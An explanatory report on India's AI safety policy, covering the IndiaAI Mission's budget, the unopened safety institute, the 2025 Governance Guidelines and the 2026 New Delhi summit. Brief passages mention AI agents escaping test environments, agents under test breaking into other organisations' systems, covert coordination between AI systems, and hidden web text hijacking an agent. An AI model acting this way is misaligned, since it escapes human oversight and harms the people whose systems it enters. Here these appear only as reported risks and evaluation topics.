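# AI safety in India and the 2026 AI Impact Summit

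## How did India come to have an AI safety policy?

India's AI safety policy consists of older internet and data-protection law, a set of voluntary guidelines, a small programme of research grants, and a testing institute that a minister announced in January 2025 but that had not opened by early December 2026. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads the work. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and the first held in a developing country.

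People use "AI safety" for very different worries. MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024) records that when a member of parliament asked about the dangers of unregulated AI in December 2024, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, named hallucination (a model making things up), bias, misinformation and deepfakes. The summits began with worries about the most powerful models and the possibility that nobody outside the companies building them knew what they could do. Indian policy grew mostly out of worries like those Vaishnaw named, but the institute came from the summits' worries about powerful models.

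### The safety institute as an idea

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models for risk and develops ways to measure that risk. Its staff typically check whether a model can complete worrying tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and try to get around its safeguards. They then advise ministers on their findings.

*The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) traces the idea of such institutes to the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Until then, companies had briefed officials on the risks of their own models. At Bletchley, the companies present committed to independent testing of their latest models, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do the testing. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union soon followed. By June 2024,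 the British institute had tested five models.

AI safety institutes differ in where they are housed and what powers they have. The American one sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, while Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. The EU's AI Office has legal powers under the Artificial Intelligence Act. The British institute has no regulatory powers, so it relies heavily on companies choosing to share their models. Members of the Indian parliament were asking about these choices before India had an institute.

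At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to form an international network of AI safety institutes, which would share testing resources and findings. India did not sign it, but it had signed the Bletchley declaration and it joined the Seoul ministerial statement. Mohanty and Bharadwaj, writing for the think tank Carnegie India, took these two endorsements as a sign of political interest in an Indian institute.

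France hosted the third meeting in February 2025, with Prime Minister Narendra Modi as co-chair, and called it the AI Action Summit. The title no longer included "Safety", and neither did the title of the New Delhi summit, for which the organisers chose "Impact". Asianet Newsable's *India's AI Governance Guidelines to Foster Safe, Trusted Innovation* (2026) gave the scheduled dates as 16 to 20 February 2026.

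### From "AI for All" to the IndiaAI Mission

In his budget speech for 2018–19, the finance minister told NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to set up a national AI programme. NITI Aayog then produced a discussion paper, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, which SFLC.in dates to 4 June 2018. Under the slogan #AIforAll, the paper named healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport as the five sectors where AI could do the most social good. It acknowledged that India was some distance from producing pioneering AI of its own, and proposed using a "late-movers' advantage" by adapting technology developed elsewhere to Indian needs. India would then offer the results to other developing countries, serving as a "garage" for them.

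The paper treats risk mainly as a matter of ethics and privacy. NITI Aayog wanted an ethics council at each of its proposed research centres, a data-protection framework, rules made sector by sector, and wider use of international standards. A technical primer defines superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, in one sentence that ends "if it ever does". This attitude was ordinary for 2018, but much of it lasted. Seven years later, the government still preferred sector rules to a general AI law.

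India then took a larger role abroad. It was a founding member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental group that promotes responsible AI, and hosted the group's summit in December 2023, a month after Bletchley. A year later it still chaired the group's council. Vaishnaw told parliament in his December 2024 answer that India had taken the lead in developing a global framework for the safety of AI models. That was a generous description, because India had no AI safety institute at that point and had not signed the Seoul statement on the network of such institutes.

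What it did have was money on paper. On 7 March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth Rs 10,371.92 crore, as the prime minister's website announced in PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. A crore is ten million, so this came to roughly 1.25 billion US dollars at the exchange rate of the time. IndiaAI, a division of the state-owned Digital India Corporation, runs the Mission, which has seven parts or "pillars". In December 2024 the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, gave the upper house of parliament the split, in MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024):

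| Pillar | What it pays for | Rs crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | At least 10,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian-built multimodal and specialist models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | University courses, fellowships and data labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
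| Application Development | AI tools for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | Access to non-personal data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Responsible-AI projects, tools, checklists and guidelines | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar gets Rs 20.46 crore, or about 2.5 million dollars, over five years. The Mission set aside five times as much for overheads. The pillar's budget is small partly because researchers cost far less than chips, and the cabinet set it ten months before anyone announced a safety institute. The government later placed the institute under this pillar, and it is hard to see how a body that tests large models could operate on a share of that sum without drawing on the compute pillar or new money.

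Planned outlays are also a poor guide to what the government spends. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, puts spending for the entire Mission at Rs 19.24 crore in the 2024–25 financial year. For 2025–26 the ministry budgeted Rs 2,000 crore, then cut the estimate to Rs 800 crore. For 2026–27 it budgeted Rs 1,000 crore. If it spends all of that, the Mission will have used less than a fifth of its five-year total in three years. Despite the slow spending, the compute pillar still passed its target. The government counted 38,000 GPUs in December 2025, according to its press office, the Press Information Bureau, and over 45,000 by June 2026, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026). Takshashila reports that more than 85% of the compute subsidy went towards Indian generative AI models.

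By the end of 2024, the safety pillar had chosen eight projects to fund with its small share. IIT Jodhpur, one of the state-run Indian Institutes of Technology, took on machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. The National Institute of Technology Raipur took on bias in health-care systems. Other projects covered privacy, explainability, fairness testing and a toolkit for auditing algorithms. The project closest to general model evaluation was Track-LLM, a framework from the university Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham for assessing risk and transparency in large language models.

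### The announcement of January 2025

Mohanty and Bharadwaj had argued for an Indian institute in June 2024. They said it would keep India involved in international discussions and put the safety pillar in the hands of an expert body. They also expected industry to back it, because national testing capacity could help hold off burdensome regulation. On that reasoning, the institute would partly substitute for a law.

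MeitY consulted companies, academics, civil-society groups and international bodies on what an AI safety institute should do. In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house, asked whether the government saw the institute as an adviser rather than a regulator, and how it would choose members. Prasada's reply, in MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), listed the Mission's pillars and confirmed that the consultation had taken place, but answered neither question.

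Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), he also announced more than 18,000 GPUs for Indian users, a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models, and a batch of funded applications. The institute was one item in a package that was mostly about building AI. It was to do research on Indian datasets, fitted to the country's languages and social conditions, through partner institutions around a small hub. IndiaAI also opened a second call for safety projects, covering watermarking, risk assessment, stress testing, ethical frameworks and deepfake detection. In October 2026, a contributed article in Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), was still arguing for an institute.

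### Why the government did not want a new law

Vaishnaw had set out the basic position in April 2023, in a written submission to the lower house. He acknowledged ethical concerns and risks and pointed to NITI Aayog's papers on responsible AI, but wrote that the government had no plans to pass an AI law or curb the technology's growth, as Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth* reported. The concern about slowing growth persisted. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a backgrounder for the summit, includes among its key points that the official framework puts innovation ahead of restraint.

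By December 2024 the ministry had a fuller argument, that existing law already covered the harms it cared about. The main instrument is Section 79 of the Information Technology Act of 2000, which gives intermediaries, such as social networks, conditional immunity from liability for what their users post. To keep that immunity, platforms must meet duties set by the IT Rules of 2021, including the quick removal of prohibited misinformation and deepfakes. If a platform neglects these duties, prosecutors can pursue it under any law that applies. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 also places obligations on anyone who handles personal data.

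This remedy suits a deepfake on a social network. It is much less useful for a bank's faulty lending model, where no platform is carrying anyone's content, or for a chatbot that helps someone write malware. The government leaves cases like the bank's to sector regulators, as NITI Aayog suggested in 2018, but the malware case has no obvious regulator. Some regulators have acted, and Mint reports that the Reserve Bank of India released draft guidelines on model risk in June 2026.

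A government-appointed committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, took the same position in the Governance Guidelines, the non-binding framework of November 2025. *AI regulatory roadmap unveiled* (Sharma, 2025) reported that the committee favoured existing law but noted that the rules on intermediaries would eventually need review. A press report reproduced on Nilesh Singit's website quoted the committee as saying that a separate law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks". S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, added that the government would legislate if the need arose. Officials also hoped that engineering would do some of what a law would otherwise do, an idea they call the techno-legal approach. The Press Information Bureau (2025) cited state-funded research on deepfake detection and privacy tools as an example.

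The case for waiting depends mostly on "the current assessment of risks". Waiting is reasonable if somebody is measuring the risks and will notice when they change, but the Indian body meant to do this was not yet running. The Supreme Court lawyer N. S. Nappinai raised a different objection in NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*. She accepted the intermediary rules as a stopgap but said that regulation had to reach anyone who uses AI. By then, in November 2026, the ministry was preparing a consultation paper on AI regulation.

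### Timeline

- **June 2018:** NITI Aayog publishes its "AI for All" strategy as a discussion paper.
- **April 2023:** Vaishnaw tells parliament that the government plans no AI law.
- **November 2023:** India signs the Bletchley declaration. On 9 November MeitY forms a subcommittee on AI governance, as the Centre for Internet & Society, a research group, records.
- **December 2023:** India hosts the summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence.
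- **7 March 2024:** The cabinet approves the IndiaAI Mission.
- **May 2024:** India joins the Seoul ministerial statement but does not sign up to the network of institutes.
- **6 January 2025:** The subcommittee publishes its report on governance guidelines.
- **End of January 2025:** Vaishnaw announces the IndiaAI Safety Institute.
- **February 2025:** Modi co-chairs the Paris summit.
- **5 November 2025:** MeitY releases the India AI Governance Guidelines.
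- **February 2026:** MeitY amends the IT Rules to cover synthetic content, and New Delhi hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- **April 2026:** MeitY sets up a coordinating group of ministries and an expert committee on AI, according to Mint.
- **October 2026:** Vaishnaw promises a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, as Financial Express reported.
- **24 November 2026:** Officials tell NDTV that the paper is still in internal vetting.
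- **3 December 2026:** The American AI company Anthropic says it looks forward to working with the institute once it is operational, in Business Today's *Anthropic to set up applied AI lab in India by early 2027*.

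## What does India mean by safe AI?

India's fullest official account of safe AI is in the Governance Guidelines of November 2025. On launch day the Press Information Bureau (2025) called them a framework for "safe, inclusive, and responsible AI adoption across sectors", where "safe" describes the adoption of AI. MeitY wants Indians to use AI widely and sees safety as a condition of that. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, wrote in the foreword that without strong safety measures the IndiaAI Mission's other work could slow the spread of AI.

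At the launch, Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, gave "Do No Harm" as the guiding principle, according to Republic World's *India AI Governance Guidelines Issued for Safe, Responsible AI Use Across Sectors*. Doctors use that maxim as a reason to hold back when they are unsure, but under one of the seven principles in the Guidelines, regulators should favour innovation over restraint.

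### What the committee wrote

Balaraman Ravindran's committee took its principles from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, where another committee had published seven of them for AI in finance in August 2025. It kept the name "sutras", a Sanskrit word for short, memorable rules, and adapted them to fit every sector. In the full text, which the Press Information Bureau also published, they come to this:

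| Sutra | What the committee asks for |
|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | Trust in the technology, in the organisations that build it and in the bodies that supervise it |
| People First | Human oversight, with final human control as far as possible |
| Innovation over Restraint | A preference for responsible innovation over caution, other things being equal |
| Fairness and Equity | Systems that do not discriminate, including against marginalised communities |
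| Accountability | Duties that depend on an organisation's role, the risk of harm and the care it took |
| Understandable by Design | Explanations that users and regulators can follow, where technically feasible |
| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Safeguards, early warning of anomalies, and smaller models that use fewer resources |

Read literally, Innovation over Restraint applies only when two policies are equally good in every other respect. Regulators should then choose the one that lets people build more. Policies are rarely equal in this way when a risk is serious, so the principle should have little effect in the most important cases. The Press Information Bureau's February 2026 summary includes the condition that other things be equal in its body but leaves it out of the key takeaways.

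The committee makes recommendations in six areas. For infrastructure, it wants wider access to data and chips, and tax rebates and loans for small firms that adopt AI. For capacity building, it recommends training officials, police and the public. On policy and regulation, it asks for a review of existing laws, with targeted amendments. To mitigate risk, it proposes an Indian framework for classifying risks, a national database of AI incidents, and voluntary codes. For accountability, it proposes channels for complaints and liability that rises with risk. For institutions, it recommends a coordinating group of ministries, a committee of experts and a properly funded safety institute.

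The proposals on infrastructure and training are mostly about spreading AI, but the committee also connected them to safety. Developers need representative Indian test data to check whether a system treats Indians fairly, and a lot of computing power to test safeguards for a whole population.

### Loss of control is on the list

The committee named six kinds of risk:

1. Malicious use, such as deepfakes, poisoned training data and hostile inputs to critical infrastructure.
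2. Bias and discrimination, for example when inaccurate data costs someone a job.
3. Transparency failures, such as training a system on personal data without consent.
4. Systemic risks from market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation.
5. Loss of control over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety.
6. Threats to national security, including disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons.

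It also singled out children, whom recommendation algorithms can exploit, and women, who bear the brunt of sexual deepfakes.

India officially recognises loss of control as a risk, but the ten-point overview near the front of the Guidelines leaves it out and lists the other five kinds of risk. A minister or journalist who read only the overview would not know that the committee had considered loss of control.

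The committee meant something fairly modest by "safe AI". It observed that AI systems can change in ways that are hard to predict, and recommended that a person be able to review or override their outputs at critical points. For systems that work too fast for this, as in high-speed share trading, it suggested circuit breakers and automatic limits. For critical sectors, it added regular testing and audit trails. These precautions are sensible for a system that makes mistakes but weaker against one that hides what it is doing, because a human reviewer sees only the outputs that come up for review.

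The committee did consider this possibility, warning in a passage on foresight that advanced systems might create covert protocols or work together in ways that lead to a "disruptive loss of control". Its introduction also cites experts who think AI could outperform people at scientific research and creative work within a decade. NITI Aayog was more doubtful in 2018, when it wrote "if it ever does". But the committee responded by recommending foresight research, simulation exercises and new laws for emerging risks and capabilities, which its action plan lists as "long-term" without giving a year.

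### The case for including inclusion

The best argument for a distinctively Indian view of safety is that many harms depend on where people use a system. Indian law bans tests to determine the sex of a foetus, because families have used the results to abort girls. The committee pointed out that someone could use AI models that analyse radiology images to get around the ban. Such a model would do harm by being accurate, so testers in London or San Francisco looking for errors and dangerous knowledge would have no reason to mark it down.

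A developer abroad might also miss caste bias, checking a recruitment tool for bias by race and sex but never thinking of surnames, which often reveal caste in India. Existing law gives some protection, and the committee listed the Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989 among the statutes that could apply to discriminatory hiring tools. The committee mentioned caste only in the title of that Act, which is surprisingly little for a framework that refers so often to India's unique social context.

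A written warning doesn't help someone who cannot read it, and most people who might need a complaints form could not use one in English. The committee therefore asked companies to offer complaint channels in several languages and formats.

In a more ambitious version of the argument, exclusion from AI is itself a harm. If drug regulators approve a bad drug, everyone can see the victims, but if they delay a good one, people die and nobody attributes the deaths to the regulator. Similarly, if AI can read chest scans well, a district hospital without it misses tuberculosis cases it could have caught. The committee noted that cities were ahead of rural areas in adopting AI, and that uptake was uneven in agriculture, education and health care.

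The World Bank took a similar view in its October 2026 World Development Report, which covers what AI means for the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. The Bank advised governments to expand affordable computing and local-language data, and to rely first on voluntary standards and existing laws, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*.

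It is fair to object that exclusion is not a property of any AI system. A missing bridge may be a more urgent problem than an unsafe one, but engineers who called both "unsafe" would have trouble discussing bridges that might collapse.

### What the inclusive reading cannot detect

An AI model that is fluent in every major Indian language, shows no caste or gender bias, and costs almost nothing to use would pass any test of inclusion. It might also be able to break into a power grid's control systems, and none of those tests would reveal this. Inclusion scores could even rise along with the danger, since more capable models tend to be better at both Marathi and hacking.

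The committee did not propose a test for such capabilities, or a level of capability at which a company should withhold a model. It wanted India's risk framework to rest on empirical evidence of harm, and it told regulators to prioritise "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being". The word "threat" leaves some room for dangers that have not yet materialised, but there is no empirical evidence of harm from a capability that nobody has misused.

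The proposed incident database has the same difficulty. The main text of the committee's report uses the OECD's definition, under which an AI incident has to lead to a specific harm. The glossary's definition is broader and includes unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm. If an agent slipped out of its test environment and engineers caught it before it did any harm, the event would count under the glossary's definition but not the OECD's. For anyone worried about loss of control, such near misses are the most useful entries the database could have.

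The committee replied that India should govern the applications of AI through sector regulators, leave the underlying technology alone, and keep the option of making voluntary measures compulsory later. The news agency ANI reported that Prasada, the junior IT minister, said the Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI. His claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the Guidelines are not binding and so cannot forbid anything.

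The government has done more on cybersecurity. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, released a blueprint on AI-assisted cyber threats in May 2026 and guidelines for AI security audits that November. Mint's one-year review counted both as progress but said it was still unknown how well the technical safeguards worked.

The disagreement is about whether a model can be dangerous before anyone puts it to a particular use. If it can't, the committee's approach is adequate, because the bank regulator can watch banks and the health ministry can watch hospitals. If it can, for instance because thieves copy it or it acts on its own during testing, somebody has to examine the model itself.

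Inclusion need not dilute safety in principle, since the committee added Indian harms to the usual list of risks and kept loss of control on it. But the priorities do dilute safety, because regulators rank risks by visible harm and the safety pillar has little money. Work on risks that have not yet harmed anyone is therefore likely to be delayed.

### A farm-advice chatbot, measured three ways

An imaginary chatbot advises farmers in Marathi, the main language of the state of Maharashtra. A cotton grower asks aloud which pesticide to use and how much to mix, and the chatbot answers by voice. A company built the chatbot on another firm's large language model, and a newer version can also order supplies.

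Someone with a development view of safety would first ask who can use the chatbot, including whether it understands rural dialects over a bad phone line and whether women who farm use it as much as men do. She would then ask whether it helps. She could offer it in 100 villages chosen at random, leave another 100 without it, and compare yields, pesticide spending and income after a season. On this view, the chatbot fails if it makes no difference or if only the better-off farmers gain.

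Someone concerned with present harms would collect wrong answers. Suppose nine users in ten speak standard Marathi and are told a safe dose 98% of the time. The tenth speaks Bhili, a language of tribal communities in the region, and is told a safe dose 80% of the time. The average is 96.2% even though a fifth of the answers to Bhili speakers are unsafe, so they would report the result for the worst-served group. They would also check whether anyone had fallen ill, whether farmers could complain in their own language, what the company did with farmers' data, and who would pay for a ruined crop.

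These two evaluators could disagree about whether to launch. Without the chatbot, a Bhili speaker might ask the pesticide dealer, who earns more by selling more. If the dealer gets the dose wrong 30% of the time, the chatbot is an improvement even where it performs worst, and the evaluator who takes the development view would favour launching it now. The present-harms reviewer would say that the company knows in advance which users the chatbot will fail, and could have it refuse Bhili questions about doses until its answers improve.

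A frontier-risk evaluator, who worries about what the most capable models could do, would pay little attention to farming. She would test the underlying model with its safeguards off to see how far it could get into a simulated computer network and whether it could help someone make a chemical weapon. With the safeguards back on, she would try dangerous requests in both Marathi and English. For the version that places orders, she would check whether hidden text on a web page could hijack it, whether it stayed within its permissions when a task became difficult, and whether the company could stop it partway through a task.

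The answers might well be reassuring for a small model. But the findings about the underlying model would be the same if a bank were using it, so neither the agriculture ministry nor the central bank has much reason to do this work.

### Whether the language changed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, American AI companies disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Indian officials sounded different by October, but they had started moving towards regulation before the disclosures. In December 2025, Krishnan said the ministry planned no dedicated AI law. By late April 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) had reported that the government's new coordinating group would push for a unified legal framework covering developers of large language models and chatbots.

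On 19 July, before most of the disclosures, Krishnan called for "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow", according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). As evidence, he cited the United States, once the most vocal opponent of regulation, which now limited access to certain frontier models.

The main change in the autumn was in how officials described the risk. At the launch of the World Bank's report on 8 October, Krishnan said that existential risks were now "laid out far more explicitly". Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* quotes Vaishnaw on 23 October as saying that the risks had "crossed a threshold" and that the time for a law had come. He wanted human control over agents and models, and "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control", but did not say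 who would stop them. Business Today's *‘Time has come’* reports that the ministry was also exploring limits on how far AI agents may act by themselves. In these reports, neither man gave a particular incident as the reason.

Officials continued to use the older vocabulary alongside the new. *India's AI regulation plan* in the Financial Express reported that Vaishnaw's five themes for the consultation paper were safety, humanity, skilling, inclusivity and harm mitigation, and that he promised no section of society would be left behind. He dwelt on deepfakes and put the primary responsibility for safety on industry. On 24 November, officials who spoke to NDTV still wanted to use existing laws wherever they could, and mentioned deepfakes, impersonation and misrepresentation. They were also looking at standards for testing the safety and reliability of models.

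On 16 November, NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* cited unnamed sources who said the government was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. The ministry had not published such a proposal by then. It would be the biggest departure from the Guidelines, because it would regulate models according to their power, whereas the committee had chosen a year earlier to regulate only their uses.

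## What did the 2026 AI Impact Summit agree on?

The AI Impact Summit ran in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, three months after the Guidelines came out, and India brought the same priorities to it. Governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding statement about spreading the benefits of AI. Thirteen AI companies voluntarily pledged to publish data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages. Neither the declaration nor the pledges cover dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

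### The event

The first summit, at Bletchley Park, was a closed meeting about risk. India let in the public, which Krishnan described as a deliberate effort to democratise the summit, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The consultancy DGA Group counted over 300,000 registered delegates and over 500 sessions in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie India essay collection, put attendance at about 600,000, with more than 300 exhibitors.

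The organisers built the programme around one mantra ("impact"), three sutras (People, Planet and Progress) and seven chakras. These sutras are separate from the seven in the Guidelines. The chakras (Sanskrit for "wheels") were themes, each with its own working group: human capital, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience, science, democratising AI resources, and social good.

About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. The leaders of Brazil, France and Spain attended, as did UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, cancelled days before his speech, and Bill Gates withdrew hours before his.

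NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* noted that neither the United States nor China sent its head of state. The United States did send a large delegation of officials and executives, while TIME reported that China was "all but absent". According to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank IAPS, Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led a smaller Chinese delegation than the one in Paris and mostly repeated his government's support for global AI governance and open-source models. The summit fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, which partly explains China's limited presence, but earlier reports had also suggested that China meant to observe and learn without dominating the discussion.

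The thin Chinese attendance left a gap in the programme, because open models were a recurring topic and Chinese companies make most of the leading ones. The Chinese product that drew the most attention was a robot dog. Staff from India's Galgotias University presented it as their own work, and the government asked them to leave.

The organisers struggled with the crowds. Nolan's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that police closed roads for visiting leaders and executives, and the traffic jams stranded speakers across the city. One was Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI risks. He had to address an event about the report by video. Exhibitors said they had to leave the hall without warning on the first day to make way for a visit by Modi, and the gates stayed shut until about 6 p.m. The Star's *A bit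 late, but India joins the AI race* (2026) also mentioned accreditation glitches and last-minute schedule changes.

The public could attend the summit but had little influence on it. According to *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by the digital policy research group DFRLab, the summit centred on governments and corporations, while civil-society groups and workers' organisations lacked robust representation. Workers had a stake because one of the summit's seven themes was about retraining them.

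The summit had more success with business. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that Vaishnaw expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and deep technology within two years. The conglomerates Reliance and Adani together pledged $210 billion, but Reliance spread its share over seven years and Adani's runs to 2035, so these pledges alone do not support the two-year figure. Brookings called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

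### The New Delhi Declaration

The official text, which India’s Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, has a section for each chakra. In each section the endorsers state a general aim and then mention the projects connected with it:

| Theme | What the endorsers agreed on | Projects they mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | All countries need affordable access to the resources for building and using AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
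| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption, including of open-source applications, can drive development | Global AI Impact Commons |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trust in AI depends on secure and robust systems | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note |
| Science | Researchers in more countries need AI infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Collaboration can widen access to information and services | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
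| Human capital | Workers, officials and the public need AI skills | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI's growing use of energy makes efficient systems important | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

The endorsers wrote that they "take note of" most of these projects. Diplomats use that phrase to acknowledge that something exists without committing to it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, at least once under every theme. The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear.

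In the passage closest to safety, headed "Secure and Trusted AI", governments agreed that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust". They recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation, and added that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained important. Security usually means protecting a system from attackers, or protecting the public from people who misuse it. Only the words "trustworthy" and "robust" might cover harm that an AI system causes without an attacker. India's own Guidelines are more explicit, because Ravindran's committee at least included loss of control in its list of risks.

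Some of this vagueness came from bargaining. DGA Group thought governments had softened certain provisions under outside pressure, and pointed out that "inclusivity", a central theme of Modi's speech, is missing from the text. A planned "AI Safety Commons" also became the "Trusted AI Commons". The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that its secretariat sent to member states on 10 February, already has the new name and matches the final text almost word for word. Negotiators had therefore largely settled the wording before the summit opened, which left leaders little to decide except whether to endorse it.

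Reports give different totals for the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers because governments kept joining after its release. The 88 endorsers when the text came out on 21 February were 86 countries and two organisations, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). The organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The foreign ministry's list now has 92 endorsers, 90 of them countries. Headlines about "91 nations" count the two organisations as countries.

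### Compared with Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The New Delhi text has by far the most endorsers of the four summit declarations, and governments wrote the least about risk in it. Singh and colleagues counted the references to AI safety in each, and their figures fall at every summit:

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | References to AI safety | Main treatment of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, China and India | 15 | Risks from the most capable models, and cooperation to study them |
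| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, without China or India | 14 | A call for safety institutes and a network to connect them |
| Paris, 2025 | 57 or 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US or UK | 6 | Sustainability, human rights and inclusion |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, UK, China and Russia | 0 | Security and trust as conditions for adoption |

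(Singh and colleagues give both figures for Paris. For Seoul they count nine countries but name ten.)

Britain had refused to endorse the Paris statement, saying that it was unclear about global governance and did too little about national security. The American objection was closer to the opposite, as Vice President J.D. Vance warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech. Both governments endorsed the New Delhi text. In Singh and colleagues' collection, Bharadwaj credits India with balancing divergent approaches to AI, and the agreement was a diplomatic achievement. Iran and Israel both endorsed it, as did Russia and Ukraine. But governments this hostile to one another can agree most easily on a text that requires nothing of them. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance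 of AI, and his government could endorse the Declaration without contradicting him.

None of the four texts is binding. DFRLab defends the New Delhi summit on this point, noting that the earlier summits did not aim to produce binding standards and concentrated on practical results. It is therefore fairer to compare the summits by those results. The main result of Bletchley was government testing of new models.

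In Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from a database of AI policy documents, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among them, along with the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. According to IAPS, each company had to assess risks throughout a model's life, define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model it could not keep below that level. Several companies have yet to publish the safety frameworks they promised, but the stronger pledge gave outsiders specific terms to hold them to.

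### The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments

Vaishnaw announced the companies' pledges on 19 February. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The six American ones are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* named four Indian model developers, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. All six American companies had also signed pledges in Seoul, so on paper the new pledges add to their earlier ones.

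In the pledge on usage, companies promised to analyse how people use their AI systems and to publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form. Policymakers and researchers could then study AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. According to *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, the companies are to publish by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027.

Governments have good reason to want this information, because a labour ministry cannot see what people type into a chatbot and the company that runs it can. If the data showed that a tenth of Indian users were asking for help with bookkeeping, the ministry would know to watch that occupation. It would still need employment records from before and after to learn whether accountancy firms had hired fewer graduates as a result. Companies also hold all the underlying data and choose how to aggregate it, so outsiders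 could not easily check a reassuring summary.

The pledge on languages, titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", aims to ensure the "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Companies and governments would work together on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages, and the companies would keep "flexibility" over their tools and methods. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, considered the pledge a first of its kind and credited years of research and advocacy for getting it into the text.

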